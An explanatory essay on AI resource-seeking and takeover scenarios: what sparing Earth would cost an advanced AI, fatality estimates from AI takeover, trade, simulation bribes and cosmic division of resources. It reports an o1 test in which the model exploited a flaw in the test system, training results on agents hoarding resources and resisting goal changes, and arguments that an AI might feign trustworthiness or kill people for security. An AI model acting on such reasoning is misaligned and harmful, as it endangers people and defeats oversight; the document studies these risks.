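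An AI with a limited goal could still find uses for more resources. Bostrom considers an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to keep checking indefinitely that there were 32, if it had nothing better to do and checking had no downside. He also argues that an AI that cares only about its home planet could use the rest of the cosmos to plan better for that planet and defend it.

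These examples assume that the AI gives up or risks almost nothing to get the extra resources. If each check removed nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, 20 checks would reduce the chance of a mistake to at most one in 10²⁰. Another check would not be worth even a one in 10²⁰ risk of provoking an attack that destroyed the paperclips. So an AI with such a goal can be easy to deter when other agents are present, even if it would acquire resources without limit in an empty universe.

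Goals can also be short-term. An AI that cares only about finishing a task this week has no use for a galaxy millions of light-years away, although it might still want more nearby computers. Other goals concern conduct. Tarsney allows that an agent averse to taking what belongs to others could turn down power it would otherwise want. But if designers knew nothing about an agent's values, they would have no more reason to expect it to be averse to power than attracted to it.

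However, designers choose how AI systems are trained, so the goals of real systems need not resemble a random draw from all possible goals. Tarsney says explicitly that he has not shown they would. How well these theorems predict an AI's behaviour therefore depends on how well training controls its goals.

Instructing an AI to stop at "good enough" may not work either. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that an agent could meet a modest target by building a second, powerful agent without that limit.

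### What trained systems have done

Some simple systems have gathered resources well past the point of usefulness. Thorstad describes a 2022 result in which an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. In another result from that year, an agent learned to harvest trees where there were many, then deforested new environments by continuing to cut as fast as it could. Each agent had learned a habit that worked during training and kept it when conditions changed. Nobody had deliberately designed either one to seek unlimited resources.

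Early studies of language models also found some signs of resource-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites a 2023 finding that models trained to maximize their score in games took the most power-seeking actions. It also cites evidence that language models can come to express a greater desire to acquire resources and avoid changes to their goals. Negative feedback may not fix this, because seeking power often brings useful results and training could reward a system for doing it discreetly.

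Thorstad reads the evidence on language models more optimistically. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. He concludes that such models understand human instructions too well to pursue a badly worded goal regardless of the harm.

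That was an informal exchange with a model he describes as far from the best, and it tested the model's answers rather than its actions. The game results involved actions, but only inside games. Neither measured whether a system valued its thousandth unit of a resource less than its first. None of these systems could have taken control of a star, so their behaviour is weak evidence about one that could.

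### Half the supply, or a fight for all of it

Whether an AI cooperates could depend on how its values change with scale. Suppose it can either peacefully take half of a supply 10²⁰ times its present holdings, or fight for all of it, with a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of keeping only what it has now.

If value is proportional to resources, the AI fights, since an expected 0.9 of the supply is better than 0.5. If value instead rises with the logarithm of resources, measured in units of its present holdings, the comparison is

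$$\ln\left(0.5\times10^{20}\right) = 45.4 \qquad 0.9\,\ln\left(10^{20}\right) + 0.1\,\ln 1 = 41.4$$

and the AI accepts half. Doubling its share would add only 0.7 to the value of the deal, while losing the fight would cost it all 45.4.

The next table gives the value of each choice as a fraction of the value of owning everything. Owning more than a millionth of the supply adds no value for the satiable agent.

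| How value depends on resources | Accepting half | Fighting | Chance of winning needed to make it fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.50 | 0.90 | 50% |
| Square root | 0.71 | 0.90 | 71% |
| Logarithm | 0.985 | 0.90 | 98.5% |
| Satiable | 1 | 0.90 | Almost 100% |

The square-root agent shows that diminishing returns do not guarantee peace unless they diminish quickly enough. A satiable goal would not help either if satisfying it took more than half the supply.

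For the logarithmic agent, the size of the supply makes a difference. If S is the supply as a multiple of its present holdings, it fights only if its chance of winning is higher than

$$1 - \frac{\ln 2}{\ln S}$$

If its chance of winning is 90%, the agent fights over any supply smaller than 1,024 times its holdings and accepts half of anything larger. The abundance of a supercluster would therefore make this agent more peaceful, but not the proportional agent, which fights whenever its chance of winning is above 50%, however much there is to share.

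### Impatience

An impatient agent would give little weight to most of a supercluster because it is very far away. If an agent values resources 2% less for each year it has to wait, a supply 10²⁰ times its present holdings is worth no more to it than those holdings if it takes about 2,300 years to arrive. In that time, light crosses only about 2% of the Milky Way. The agent would value a supply of that size at the edge of case A more than its present holdings only if its discount rate were below about one part in 7 million per year.

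Such an agent would see the Solar System as almost the whole supply, and could fight over it. Suppose the logarithmic agent counts only nearby resources, which total 100 times what it holds. Sharing them equally is worth 3.9 to the agent and fighting for them is worth 4.1, so it fights, although it would have shared a supercluster.

An impatient agent, one that discounts the future, may still keep expanding. Bostrom notes that it also discounts the resources it would use to launch probes later, so each launch can remain worthwhile when its time comes. Meanwhile, it could compete hard for whatever was closest.

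Sandberg and colleagues expect advanced civilizations to be patient. A mature civilization would face fewer dangers, so it would have less reason to fear dying out before it could enjoy a later reward. Only patient civilizations would undertake projects that take millions of years, so those acting on the largest scales would tend to be patient. Neither reason applies to an AI in a precarious position. If its operators might replace it next year, it would have reason to act quickly even if its goals placed no special value on the present.

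### Security

An agent with modest needs might take far more than it uses to protect what it has. Bostrom's AI that cares only about its home planet has this motive, and it could keep adding defences even as each new one improved its safety less than the last.

Security can be harder to satisfy than other wants because it depends on what others have. If two agents each feel safe only with 10% more than the other, no division will satisfy both, however large the supply is, but an equal split will if each feels safe with half as much as the other. How much each needs to feel safe depends on whether attack or defence is easier, which also affects how many parties could divide a supply peacefully.

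Distrust can undo the agreement in the half-or-fight example. The logarithmic agent accepted half because it expected to keep it. If it thought there was more than about a 9% chance that the other side would later break the deal and leave it with only its original holdings, it would do better to fight, provided that winning removed the threat for good. For the satiable agent, the threshold is 10%, even though it could use only a millionth of the supply it would be fighting for.

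Sandberg and colleagues consider the opposite possibility, that civilizations with bounded goals might stay at home. They estimate that by waiting for a colder sky, such a civilization could power an enormous amount of computation with only a planet's worth of matter. They think these civilizations might be common, but they call the strategy risky, because others might be expanding, and some civilizations may be too impatient to wait.

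A civilization that waited could also lose its territory to latecomers, so Sandberg and colleagues suggest that it would leave automated guards to stop others from using up its resources or launching self-copying probes. It might use almost none of those resources for a trillion years and still keep everyone else from using a large region. A civilization in the Local Group would no longer need guards against outsiders once the expansion of the universe had carried every other group beyond the horizon.

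## What it would cost an advanced AI to spare humanity's share

An AI that wanted as much matter and energy as it could get might still leave Earth alone if the cost were low enough. One way to price Earth is by its sunlight. Earth has radius R and blocks a disc of area πR². The Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius d is Earth's distance from the Sun. Earth therefore receives

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = 4.5\times10^{-10}$$

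of the Sun's output, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W. The table compares this with the price in matter and in time.

| What the AI gives up | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The sunlight that reaches Earth | The Sun's output | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The same sunlight | All starlight in case B | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| The same sunlight | All starlight in case A | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Earth's matter | Solid matter in case B | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
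| Earth's matter | Solid matter in case A | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| One year's delay | Reachable galaxies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Ten years' delay | Reachable galaxies | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

An AI would lose far more from a year's delay than from leaving Earth its sunlight. The delay takes a smaller fraction, but of a far larger total. A year's delay puts whole galaxies out of reach, while Earth's sunlight is less than a billionth of one star's output. If the reachable region holds 10²¹ to 10²³ stars, an AI that gave up the whole Solar System would lose as much as it would from a delay of 2 to 160 microseconds.

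Almost all of what an AI would lose by sparing humanity therefore comes from slowing down. Ryan Greenblatt came to the same conclusion in 2025, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He expects keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Preserving Earth's environment as well would mean giving up more, but probably still less than a billionth of everything AIs could eventually reach. Keeping people only as software copies might mean giving up about a trillionth.

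An AI that means to stay in the Local Group would lose even less by waiting, because gravity will hold the group's matter together. Each year it would lose only the starlight that escaped, which is about 4 × 10⁻¹² of the energy available from fusion.

If a Dyson swarm's collectors orbited closer to the Sun than Earth does, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would not be enough to keep the planet habitable. The collectors would turn sunlight into heat and radiate it in all directions, so Earth would receive about as much infrared from the swarm as it now receives light from the Sun. The AI would also have to send this heat elsewhere or screen Earth from it. At one kilogram per square metre, even a screen 1,000 times the area of Earth's disc would have less than a millionth of Mercury's mass.

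### Why a low price might go unpaid

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, argued in 2024 that an agent with nothing to gain from giving something up has no reason to do so just because the amount is small. He was answering people who expected AIs to ignore Earth because the Solar System is so large. He compared sparing Earth's sunlight to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, for $77, which is the same fraction of his fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light. Arnault, he argued, would not give a stranger $77 just because he could afford it.

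Yudkowsky argues here only that the Solar System's size would not protect people from an AI that did not care about them. He does not argue that no AI could care, and he points out that if designers could make one care, the Solar System would not need to be large. Eight billion human bodies at 100 watts each use 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

Critics reply that humanity's position differs from that of a stranger asking Arnault for money. Giving $77 to everyone on Earth would cost him more than $600 billion, but an AI would have only one Earth to spare. Humanity would also be asking to keep something it already has. These differences matter only if the AI gives some weight to prior ownership or to the species that built it. Otherwise, it would treat sparing Earth as one of many possible uses for the same resources.

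Others hope that trade would protect humanity. They cite the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which even a party that is worse at everything can gain from trade. Suppose an AI can make 100 chips or 100 songs in an hour, while a person can make one chip or two songs. If the person trades three songs for two of the AI's chips, both gain. The person gives one and a half songs for each chip, but could have made only one chip in the time it takes to make two songs. The AI gets one and a half songs for each chip, but could have made only one song in the time it takes to make a chip.

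But the law of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, and assumes that both parties keep their land and go on living, so it does not show that trading is better than taking. Yudkowsky mentions horses, many of which were slaughtered once cars had replaced them, and Native Americans, whose land was worth more to European settlers than their trade. Earth receives about 21 megawatts of sunlight for each living person. Solar panels that turned a fifth of that into electricity could power about 3,000 brain equivalents on today's AI servers, or more than 20 billion artificial minds at the Landauer limit. An AI that could take the sunlight for free would do so unless one person's work was worth more to it than all those minds' work.

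However, seizing resources usually brings losses for the attacker too. Small countries with hardly any army trade with powerful ones and mostly keep their territory, because war usually leaves both sides worse off than a deal would. AIs would also start out within a system of laws and contracts that they could use to become rich peacefully. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently advanced AI to have weapons that let it conquer with almost no losses, which would remove these reasons for restraint. AIs that already produced everything might also agree among themselves to stop honouring human property. How well trade protects humans therefore depends on how evenly matched the two sides are and how well the AIs can coordinate.

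Yudkowsky's argument also requires at least one powerful AI that keeps wanting more. As evidence that training favours persistence, he cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system and used it to start a new copy of the program that would reveal the secret text o1 was looking for. This shows that an AI can be very persistent at an assigned task, but not that it would want all the Sun's light.

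### Earth as the nearest supply

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the formal model of resource-seeking with Benson-Tilsen, applies the same reasoning to Earth. An indifferent AI could mine asteroids and still burn all of Earth's living things for fuel.

He estimates from memory that burning a square metre of biosphere would release about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, which is roughly right for land. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release about 2 × 10²² J. Humanity uses that much energy in 37 years, and the Sun emits it in about 60 microseconds. The biosphere would therefore be a large fuel reserve for an AI confined to Earth but almost worthless as fuel to one with a Dyson swarm.

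Earth's matter also becomes less important as an AI expands. Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so it would be a major source of building material for an industry that had just begun to spread through the inner Solar System.

Soares adds a security motive. People who had built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build another that might threaten the first. He thinks killing everyone would probably be easier than watching everyone forever. Carl Shulman, who has long researched the effects of advanced AI, disagrees, arguing that several AI guards per person would use little energy compared with the people themselves. If each guard used 0.18 milliwatts, the figure for an artificial mind at the Landauer limit, 1,000 of them would need less than a fifth of a watt, while a human body uses 100 watts. An AI that had only today's hardware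 or was still fighting for control would find guards much harder to provide.

### How little concern would be enough

If humanity's survival takes so little of an AI's resources, the AI would hardly need to care about humans to spare them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued this in several replies to Soares. He estimates that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. An AI would lose the same fraction by delaying its expansion by between two days and five years, because galaxies are steadily becoming unreachable.

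A trillionth of the world's economic output is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people spend much more than that on many causes, including the environment and the welfare of animals that are useless to them. He thinks humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to weaker beings. AI systems learn from human writing, and developers train them to behave kindly, so he sees no good reason to be confident that their concern for humans would be a million times weaker than our concern for animals. Human behaviour is imperfect evidence, since people protect some endangered species but drive others to extinction when their habitat is worth more as farmland.

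Soares doubts that an AI that cared a little would care in the way people want. It might value something like human happiness and decide that redesigned humans, or simple programs that resemble them, provided more of it. It might also grant people's wishes so literally that the people destroyed themselves. By comparison, he suspects that humans would teach a young alien civilization about friendship instead of simply giving it what it wanted.

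If small preferences of every kind are common, some could be hostile, such as a slight enjoyment of power over others. Greenblatt considers a motive to kill people unlikely but possible. The argument that an AI would spare humanity because doing so takes few of its resources works only when the AI cares about the actual people alive and what they would want.

### Reasons for a selfish AI to pay

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still spare them because someone else could reward it for doing so. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) discusses this idea, which goes back at least to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. An AI that had apparently taken over the world could not be sure that the world was real, because it might be in a simulation that others had built to see how it treated its makers.

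Let p be the chance that such observers would reward it for sparing humans, and q the chance that they would reward it equally for killing them. If c is the cost of sparing humans as a fraction of the reward, a purely selfish AI should spare them when

$$p - q > c$$

For a year's delay and a reward as large as the whole reachable universe, c is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. *Alignment by default* argues that because c is so small, a similarly small chance of being in a simulation would be enough reason for the AI to spare humanity. But if the AI has no idea what the observers want, p and q are equal and it has no reason to spare anyone.

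One proposal tries to make p larger than q. Civilizations that survived building AI would promise to reward AIs elsewhere that had spared their makers. Suppose each surviving civilization set aside a millionth of its resources for this. If only one civilization in a thousand survived, and the AI valued such a distant payment at a thousandth of its face value, the offer would be worth

$$10^{-6}\times10^{-3}\times10^{-3} = 10^{-12}$$

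of a civilization's resources. That might pay for keeping people as software, but not for a month's delay, which costs about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹. Soares doubts that anyone would choose to spend so much on humans in particular. He does think an AI might store scans of human brains in case aliens someday wanted to buy them, but many people would regard that as death.

Humans could also bargain with AIs before the AIs became powerful. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes training AIs to be very risk-averse, paying them for their work and creating institutions through which people could make credible contracts with them. A cautious AI might prefer a secure income to a gamble on taking everything. But a contract protects humans in the long run only if the AI still keeps it once nobody can punish a breach. Soares warns that an AI planning to break its word would try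 to look trustworthy, so people would have to understand its reasoning well enough to tell whether it meant to keep its word.

### How much heat Earth can take

Christiano considers damage from rapid industry a more plausible danger than a Dyson swarm, because it would come much earlier. One source of damage is waste heat. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W of sunlight, after clouds, ice and other bright surfaces have reflected the rest. Extra heat equal to 1% of that would be

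$$1.2\times10^{15}\ \text{W} \approx 2.4\ \text{W per square metre}$$

over the whole surface, or about 60 times the 1.9 × 10¹³ W that humanity uses now.

We can estimate the warming from the effect of carbon dioxide. According to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the surface by about 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. In proportion, 2.4 watts per square metre would eventually cause about 1.8 °C of warming, with a range of 1.5 to 2.5 °C, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases. People could survive that, but further growth would quickly make the warming more dangerous. Heat equal to all the sunlight Earth absorbs would raise the average surface temperature to about 70 °C, even if the greenhouse effect did not get stronger.

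| Growth in energy use | Time until extra heat is 1% of absorbed sunlight | Time until it equals absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 420 years | 880 years |
| 2.3% a year | 180 years | 385 years |
| Doubling every year | 6 years | 13 years |
| Doubling every week | 6 weeks | 13 weeks |

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) studies this limit for any Earth-like planet whose inhabitants keep increasing their energy use exponentially. UC San Diego describes an illustration by the physicist Tom Murphy in which Earth's surface reaches the boiling point of water after just over 400 years of continued growth.

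Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because they mostly use sunlight Earth would have absorbed anyway. At 20% efficiency, panels would have to cover about a fifth of all land to supply 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W. An industry powered that way would compete with people for farmland long before its heat became dangerous.

### How fast industry could grow and leave

The faster rows in the table come from research on what would happen if AI and robots could do all human work. Davidson and Hadshar argue in *The industrial explosion* (2025) that AIs directing human workers could increase physical output tenfold within a few years, and that fully automated factories using today's physical technology could then build copies of themselves about once a year. They call the work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

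Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* (2026), an interview with the physicist Damon Binder, also puts the doubling time at roughly a year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. Binder bases this on tables of what each industry buys from the others, which he uses to estimate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week.

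Physics limits how short the doubling time could be, because a power source must first generate as much energy as it took to build. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* calculates how long this takes from the mass of material needed and the energy used to produce each kilogram. Suppose a solar collector weighs 50 grams for each watt it delivers, and producing a kilogram of it takes 100 million joules. Each watt of capacity then takes 5 million joules to build, which the collector generates in 58 days. Doubling every week would require much lighter collectors or much less energy per kilogram.

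All these estimates assume that AI can replace nearly all human labour. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. It concludes that such growth is plausible if AI can replace labour that broadly, but that high confidence in it is not warranted.

Moving industry into space would remove the heat limit, and energy would probably not be the main obstacle. Lifting one kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules. A solar collector weighing one kilogram per square metre and working at 20% efficiency would generate that much energy in less than three days. Even if the launch system wasted 95% of its energy, the collector would generate the energy used to launch it in less than two months. It would need additional time to generate the energy used to manufacture it.

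Current plans for data centres in orbit are far smaller. In November 2025 Google announced that it would test AI chips on two satellites by early 2027. It estimated that data centres in orbit could compete on cost if launch prices fell to about $200 per kilogram, perhaps by the mid-2030s. Data centres would have to use about 20,000 times their 2025 average of 55 gigawatts to reach the heat limit of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W, so that limit is not yet a reason to move them into space.

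Suppose an AI's industry doubles every year on Earth but only every two years in space. To respect the limit, it stops growing on Earth when its heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight, and all further growth takes place in space. Multiplying its output by another 100 takes 6.6 doublings, or about 13 years in space instead of 6.6 on Earth. The 6.6-year delay would put about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ of the reachable galaxies out of reach.

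A single patient AI could easily accept that loss. But a rival that ignored the limit would have about ten times as much industry after 6.6 years, and the restrained AI might not survive to collect any galaxies. Binder argues that such competition makes restraint unstable. Impatience would have a similar effect, since an AI that discounted the future by 2% a year would count a month's delay as a loss of about 0.17% of everything, 100 million times the share of galaxies lost in that month.

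The early period is therefore the most dangerous for humans, because Earth's energy and matter are still a large part of what an AI can use, people can still threaten it, and a few years can make the difference between winning and losing a contest with other AIs. An AI that had already spread to other stars would have little reason to return for Earth.

### Estimates of how many people would die

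Greenblatt's figures, which he describes as low-effort and very speculative, assume that AIs with goals their developers never intended have taken nearly all power.

| Cause of death | Chance that it causes extinction | Broader toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| A motive to kill or drastically alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion has not caused extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
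| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

The first row depends mainly on the argument that sparing humanity would take few resources. Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive, from their own preferences or from trade, to keep people alive. He allows a 20% chance that such a motive would fail because the AIs were impatient, were locked in a race or never acted on such a minor goal. That leaves about a 70% chance that a slight motive would exist and be enough. The danger is lower still because AIs might have stronger motives or might not want to industrialize rapidly.

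One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that an AI would have even slight concern for people at no more than 10–15%. If such concern failed to save people 20% of the time, as Greenblatt estimates, it would save them only about one time in ten overall. No superintelligence exists, so nobody has measured how much one would care about its makers, and the disagreement is mostly between guesses.

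An AI might let the oceans boil and keep people in shelters, or scan their brains and run the copies. Greenblatt counts a copy as survival only if the person consented or would accept the change after thinking it over. The methods that use the fewest resources are often the least acceptable, so how much an AI would have to give up depends partly on what people regard as staying alive.

### Survival without a fair share

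Humans could live comfortably and still lose nearly all of the future. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI and decision theory, argued in 2025 that such permanent disempowerment is the most likely result of the current course of AI development. He gave humanity a 20% chance of extinction and only about a 2% chance of obtaining a significant part of the reachable universe. He assigned most of the remaining probability to a future in which AIs keep humanity in good conditions on a tiny share. That share could be well run, since technology and good management would take little of a superintelligence's resources, but the AI could not use any matter it gave to humans. His argument still requires AIs to care enough to keep humanity at all.

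For comparison, the table divides each region equally among the people alive today and leaves nothing for artificial minds.

| Region | Equal share for each person |
|---|---|
| Everything reachable | More than two galaxies |
| Case A | One galaxy for every 63,000 people |
| Case B | Stars with the mass of 20 Suns |
| Earth's sunlight only | 21 megawatts |

Twenty-one megawatts of sunlight per person is about 9,000 times the average person's present energy use. But being confined to that share would limit how far humans could grow, and keeping it would depend on the AI's continued goodwill. The Sun will also make Earth too hot for life in about a billion years, so even if humans wanted only their own planet, they would eventually need more than their present share.

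Slight concern for humans could be enough for an AI to keep them alive, but not enough for it to give them half of the reachable universe. Half is about 500 million times as much as a billionth, and even a billionth would be about 20 galaxies, or more than 100 stars for each person alive today. An AI willing to give up a billionth to keep people alive might hand over far less, because people need only one planet to survive.

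Nesov also applies this reasoning about delay to humanity's own choices. If people waited 1,000 years before building superintelligence, they would lose about 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the reachable galaxies, a tiny fraction of the share they might lose to AIs by hurrying. People alive today would lose the most from waiting, since they might miss life-extending medical advances. A pause that long would also require every country and company able to build such an AI to hold back.

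## How a large supply might be divided, fought over or wasted

The simplest case is a single AI deciding whether to spare humanity. The supply might instead have many claimants, including states, companies, individual people, AI systems with different goals and perhaps civilizations that began elsewhere. Each would have to guess what the others might take. A larger supply would give them more to share, but it would also increase what each could gain by fighting for it.

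### Why growth can favour a peaceful split

In a 2018 talk, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that if humanity's resources suddenly grew a thousandfold, cooperating would be a safer way to gain than fighting over them. He called the idea "Paretotopian", after "Pareto improvement", economists' term for a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

The 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* illustrates the argument with two parties dividing a supply. Both can gain if the total grows, but if it is fixed, one party can gain only what the other loses. The table assumes that each party starts with half and that value rises with the logarithm of resources. Each entry is the change from that starting half. The last column assumes that a party that tries to take 90% and fails is left with what it started with.

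| Growth of the total | Equal split | Taking 90% | Being left with 10% | Chance of success needed to try for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (an ordinary year) | 0.03 | 0.62 | −1.57 | 6% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 | 41% |
| 1,000-fold | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 | 92% |
| 10²⁰-fold | 46.1 | 46.6 | 44.4 | 99% |

Taking 90% is worth 18 times as much as sharing equally in an ordinary year, but only 9% more with thousandfold growth. With that growth, even the party left with 10% ends up far better off than it began.

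The argument works only if the parties treat the whole expansion as one decision, so they would need to foresee the total and agree on a division early. At 3.5% a year, a thousandfold increase takes about 200 years, and parties that bargained over each year's growth separately would face the temptation in the first row about 200 times.

Abundance can also make fighting more attractive to a party that values resources in proportion to their amount. If a fleet uses up one star's energy, the party would not build it to capture a single star, but would build it to win a galaxy of 100 billion stars, even if the fleet raised its chance of winning by only slightly more than one in 100 billion.

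Satisfying some wants does not depend on the total supply. Drexler allows that people who compete for status might settle for being richer than their neighbours while everyone lives well. A desire for power over others is harder to accommodate, because one party can satisfy it only by making another worse off.

### Sharing with minds that benefit more

Some of the claimants could get far more benefit from each joule than a human can. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call such a mind a super-beneficiary. It might think thousands of times faster than a person and so experience thousands of years in a single year. It might also feel more pleasure. Evolution may have given humans pains stronger than their pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters as much. Engineers could leave out that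 imbalance. They could also design a mind with wishes that were very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for someone to press a particular red button at least once.

If every resource went to whoever would benefit most, humans would get nothing. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries (minds that would gain far more wellbeing from resources than humans do), and giving humans 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest. Measured by total wellbeing, the 0.01% split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that ordinary humans might find this split more than 90% as good as having everything themselves.

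A 0.01% share of the stars would come to about 17 Suns for each person alive today in case A, and one Sun for every 500 people in case B. Whether people would be 90% satisfied with that share depends on how quickly their wants level off. If value rises with the logarithm of resources and the total grows 10²⁰-fold, a 0.01% share is worth 80% as much as the whole. Reaching 90% would take 10⁴⁰-fold growth. People with satiable goals could be fully satisfied with much less.

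Shulman and Bostrom think such a deal would be harder to keep than to describe. Digital minds that copied themselves freely would soon be a large majority of voters, and could change the property laws that protected the human share. An equal basic income would also be difficult, because a payment large enough for an artificial mind would not feed a person.

They test possible restrictions on digital minds by asking what people would accept if humans could produce a baby from garden waste every few minutes. Society would probably set quotas or require parents to show that they could support their children. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make the copies share a single vote. Similar rules for digital minds would then not be discrimination against them for being digital.

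Another option is to create a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold the deal. Shulman and Bostrom recognize a moral difficulty, since many people would be troubled if parents engineered their children to consent to an arrangement.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that the argument mixes two kinds of claim. One is that a single digital mind might outweigh a human because it benefits more. The other is that a billion ordinary minds might outweigh one human because there are more of them. The difference matters for policy because limits on copying could contain claims based on numbers, but not the claim of a single mind with an enormous capacity for wellbeing.

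### The race for unclaimed space

Nobody yet owns almost any of the matter in a supercluster, and a party that waits for an agreement may find that someone else has taken it. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models what happens when the first to arrive keeps what it finds. Colonists send out "seeds", which land at "oases" such as stars, build up resources and launch more seeds. The number of new seeds that one colony can deliver to the next set of oases is

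$$G = \frac{R}{C A}$$

where R is the resources available for launching, C is the cost of each seed and A is the number of seeds that must leave for one to survive the trip.

At the front of the expansion, G has to equal 1. If it were higher, some colonists could leave sooner or fly farther and still keep up their numbers, even though fewer of their seeds would survive. They would then become the new front. This competition continues until colonists at the front use their whole surplus to stay there, so a colony might launch a trillion seeds and have only one survive.

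This makes durability very valuable. If a seed faces a constant risk per light-year, halving that risk reduces A to its square root. A trillion plain seeds are then worth as much as a million seeds with half the risk, or a thousand with a quarter of it.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The colonists use whatever supports rapid growth and abandon the rest. In case A, they would probably use the planets and asteroids, which are already scarce, and leave the thin gas that makes up most ordinary matter because it would be too slow to collect. A more patient civilization could follow and use the gas, but it might find less solid material for its machines. Hanson says his model hardly considers such slower waves.

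The model depends on several assumptions:

- Colonies have varied goals and act independently.
- Nobody enforces property rights in unoccupied systems.
- Differences in the cost of defending an oasis do not matter.
- The expansion passes through enough generations for selection to determine who leads it.

The last assumption may fail between galaxies. Sandberg's 2018 report *Space races* notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Craft that travel directly from the Solar System to distant galaxies would produce only a few generations. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson himself writes that behaviour at the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate.

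Selection for speed need not eliminate other values. A civilization that wanted to create happy lives could send its fastest craft ahead and create those lives in the territory behind them. It would lose the resources it used in the race, but it would not have to change its goals unless they slowed it down.

The energy spent on speed shows how wasteful a race could become. These figures are for accelerating one kilogram toward Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away, and don't include the energy needed to brake.

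| Speed | Energy per kilogram | Time saved over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of light speed | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ J | |
| 99.9% | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ J | 23,000 years |
| 99.99% | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ J | 2,300 years |

Each step takes more than three times as much energy as the one before and saves a tenth as much time. A civilization alone in the universe would have little reason to take the later steps, because it could still claim the galaxy if it arrived later. If a rival were close behind, arriving a few years earlier could decide which of them owned it.

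But Hanson finds that, if the risk per light-year is constant, even in a race the colonists at the front should wait to launch until growth at home starts to slow.

The first race would probably take place much closer to home. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* separates competition on Earth, in the Solar System and beyond it. The Solar System stage could give one party an overwhelming advantage, because anyone who captured 1% of the Sun's output would have about 20 million times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

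### Attack and defence between stars

Many parties can hold separate territories in peace if defenders usually win, but each has a reason to strike first if attackers usually do. Drexler's argument depends on stable defence being possible even between very unequal parties, but the essay leaves the case for that to other work.

Attackers and defenders would each have some physical advantages. A one-kilogram projectile at 99% of light speed carries as much energy as 130 million tonnes of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. It also arrives soon after the light that would reveal its launch. Defenders ten light-years away would have at most about 37 days' warning, too little time to move a planet out of the way.

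A Dyson swarm would be harder to destroy, because the projectiles would have to hit vast numbers of collectors that could change course. Dust could also wreck a fast projectile on its way. Conquest over long distances would take a lot of energy. Accelerating one kilogram to half of light speed takes as much energy as fusing 22 kilograms of hydrogen releases, while a defender already has a whole star's output and the industry to use it.

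Aiming gets worse with distance too. An attack from Andromeda would reach the Milky Way at least five million years after the light used to choose its targets had left them. This favours defenders who can move or rebuild. But nobody knows what weapons a mature civilization would have, so none of this settles which side has the advantage.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes three ways one star system could seriously harm others even if defences work. It could waste resources in a race for unclaimed space. It could create enormous suffering behind defences that nobody could break. Or it might trigger a disaster such as vacuum decay, a speculative change in the state of empty space that would spread at light speed and destroy everything it reached. With 10²¹ stars to settle, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of each settled system going wrong would lead to about a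 billion failures.

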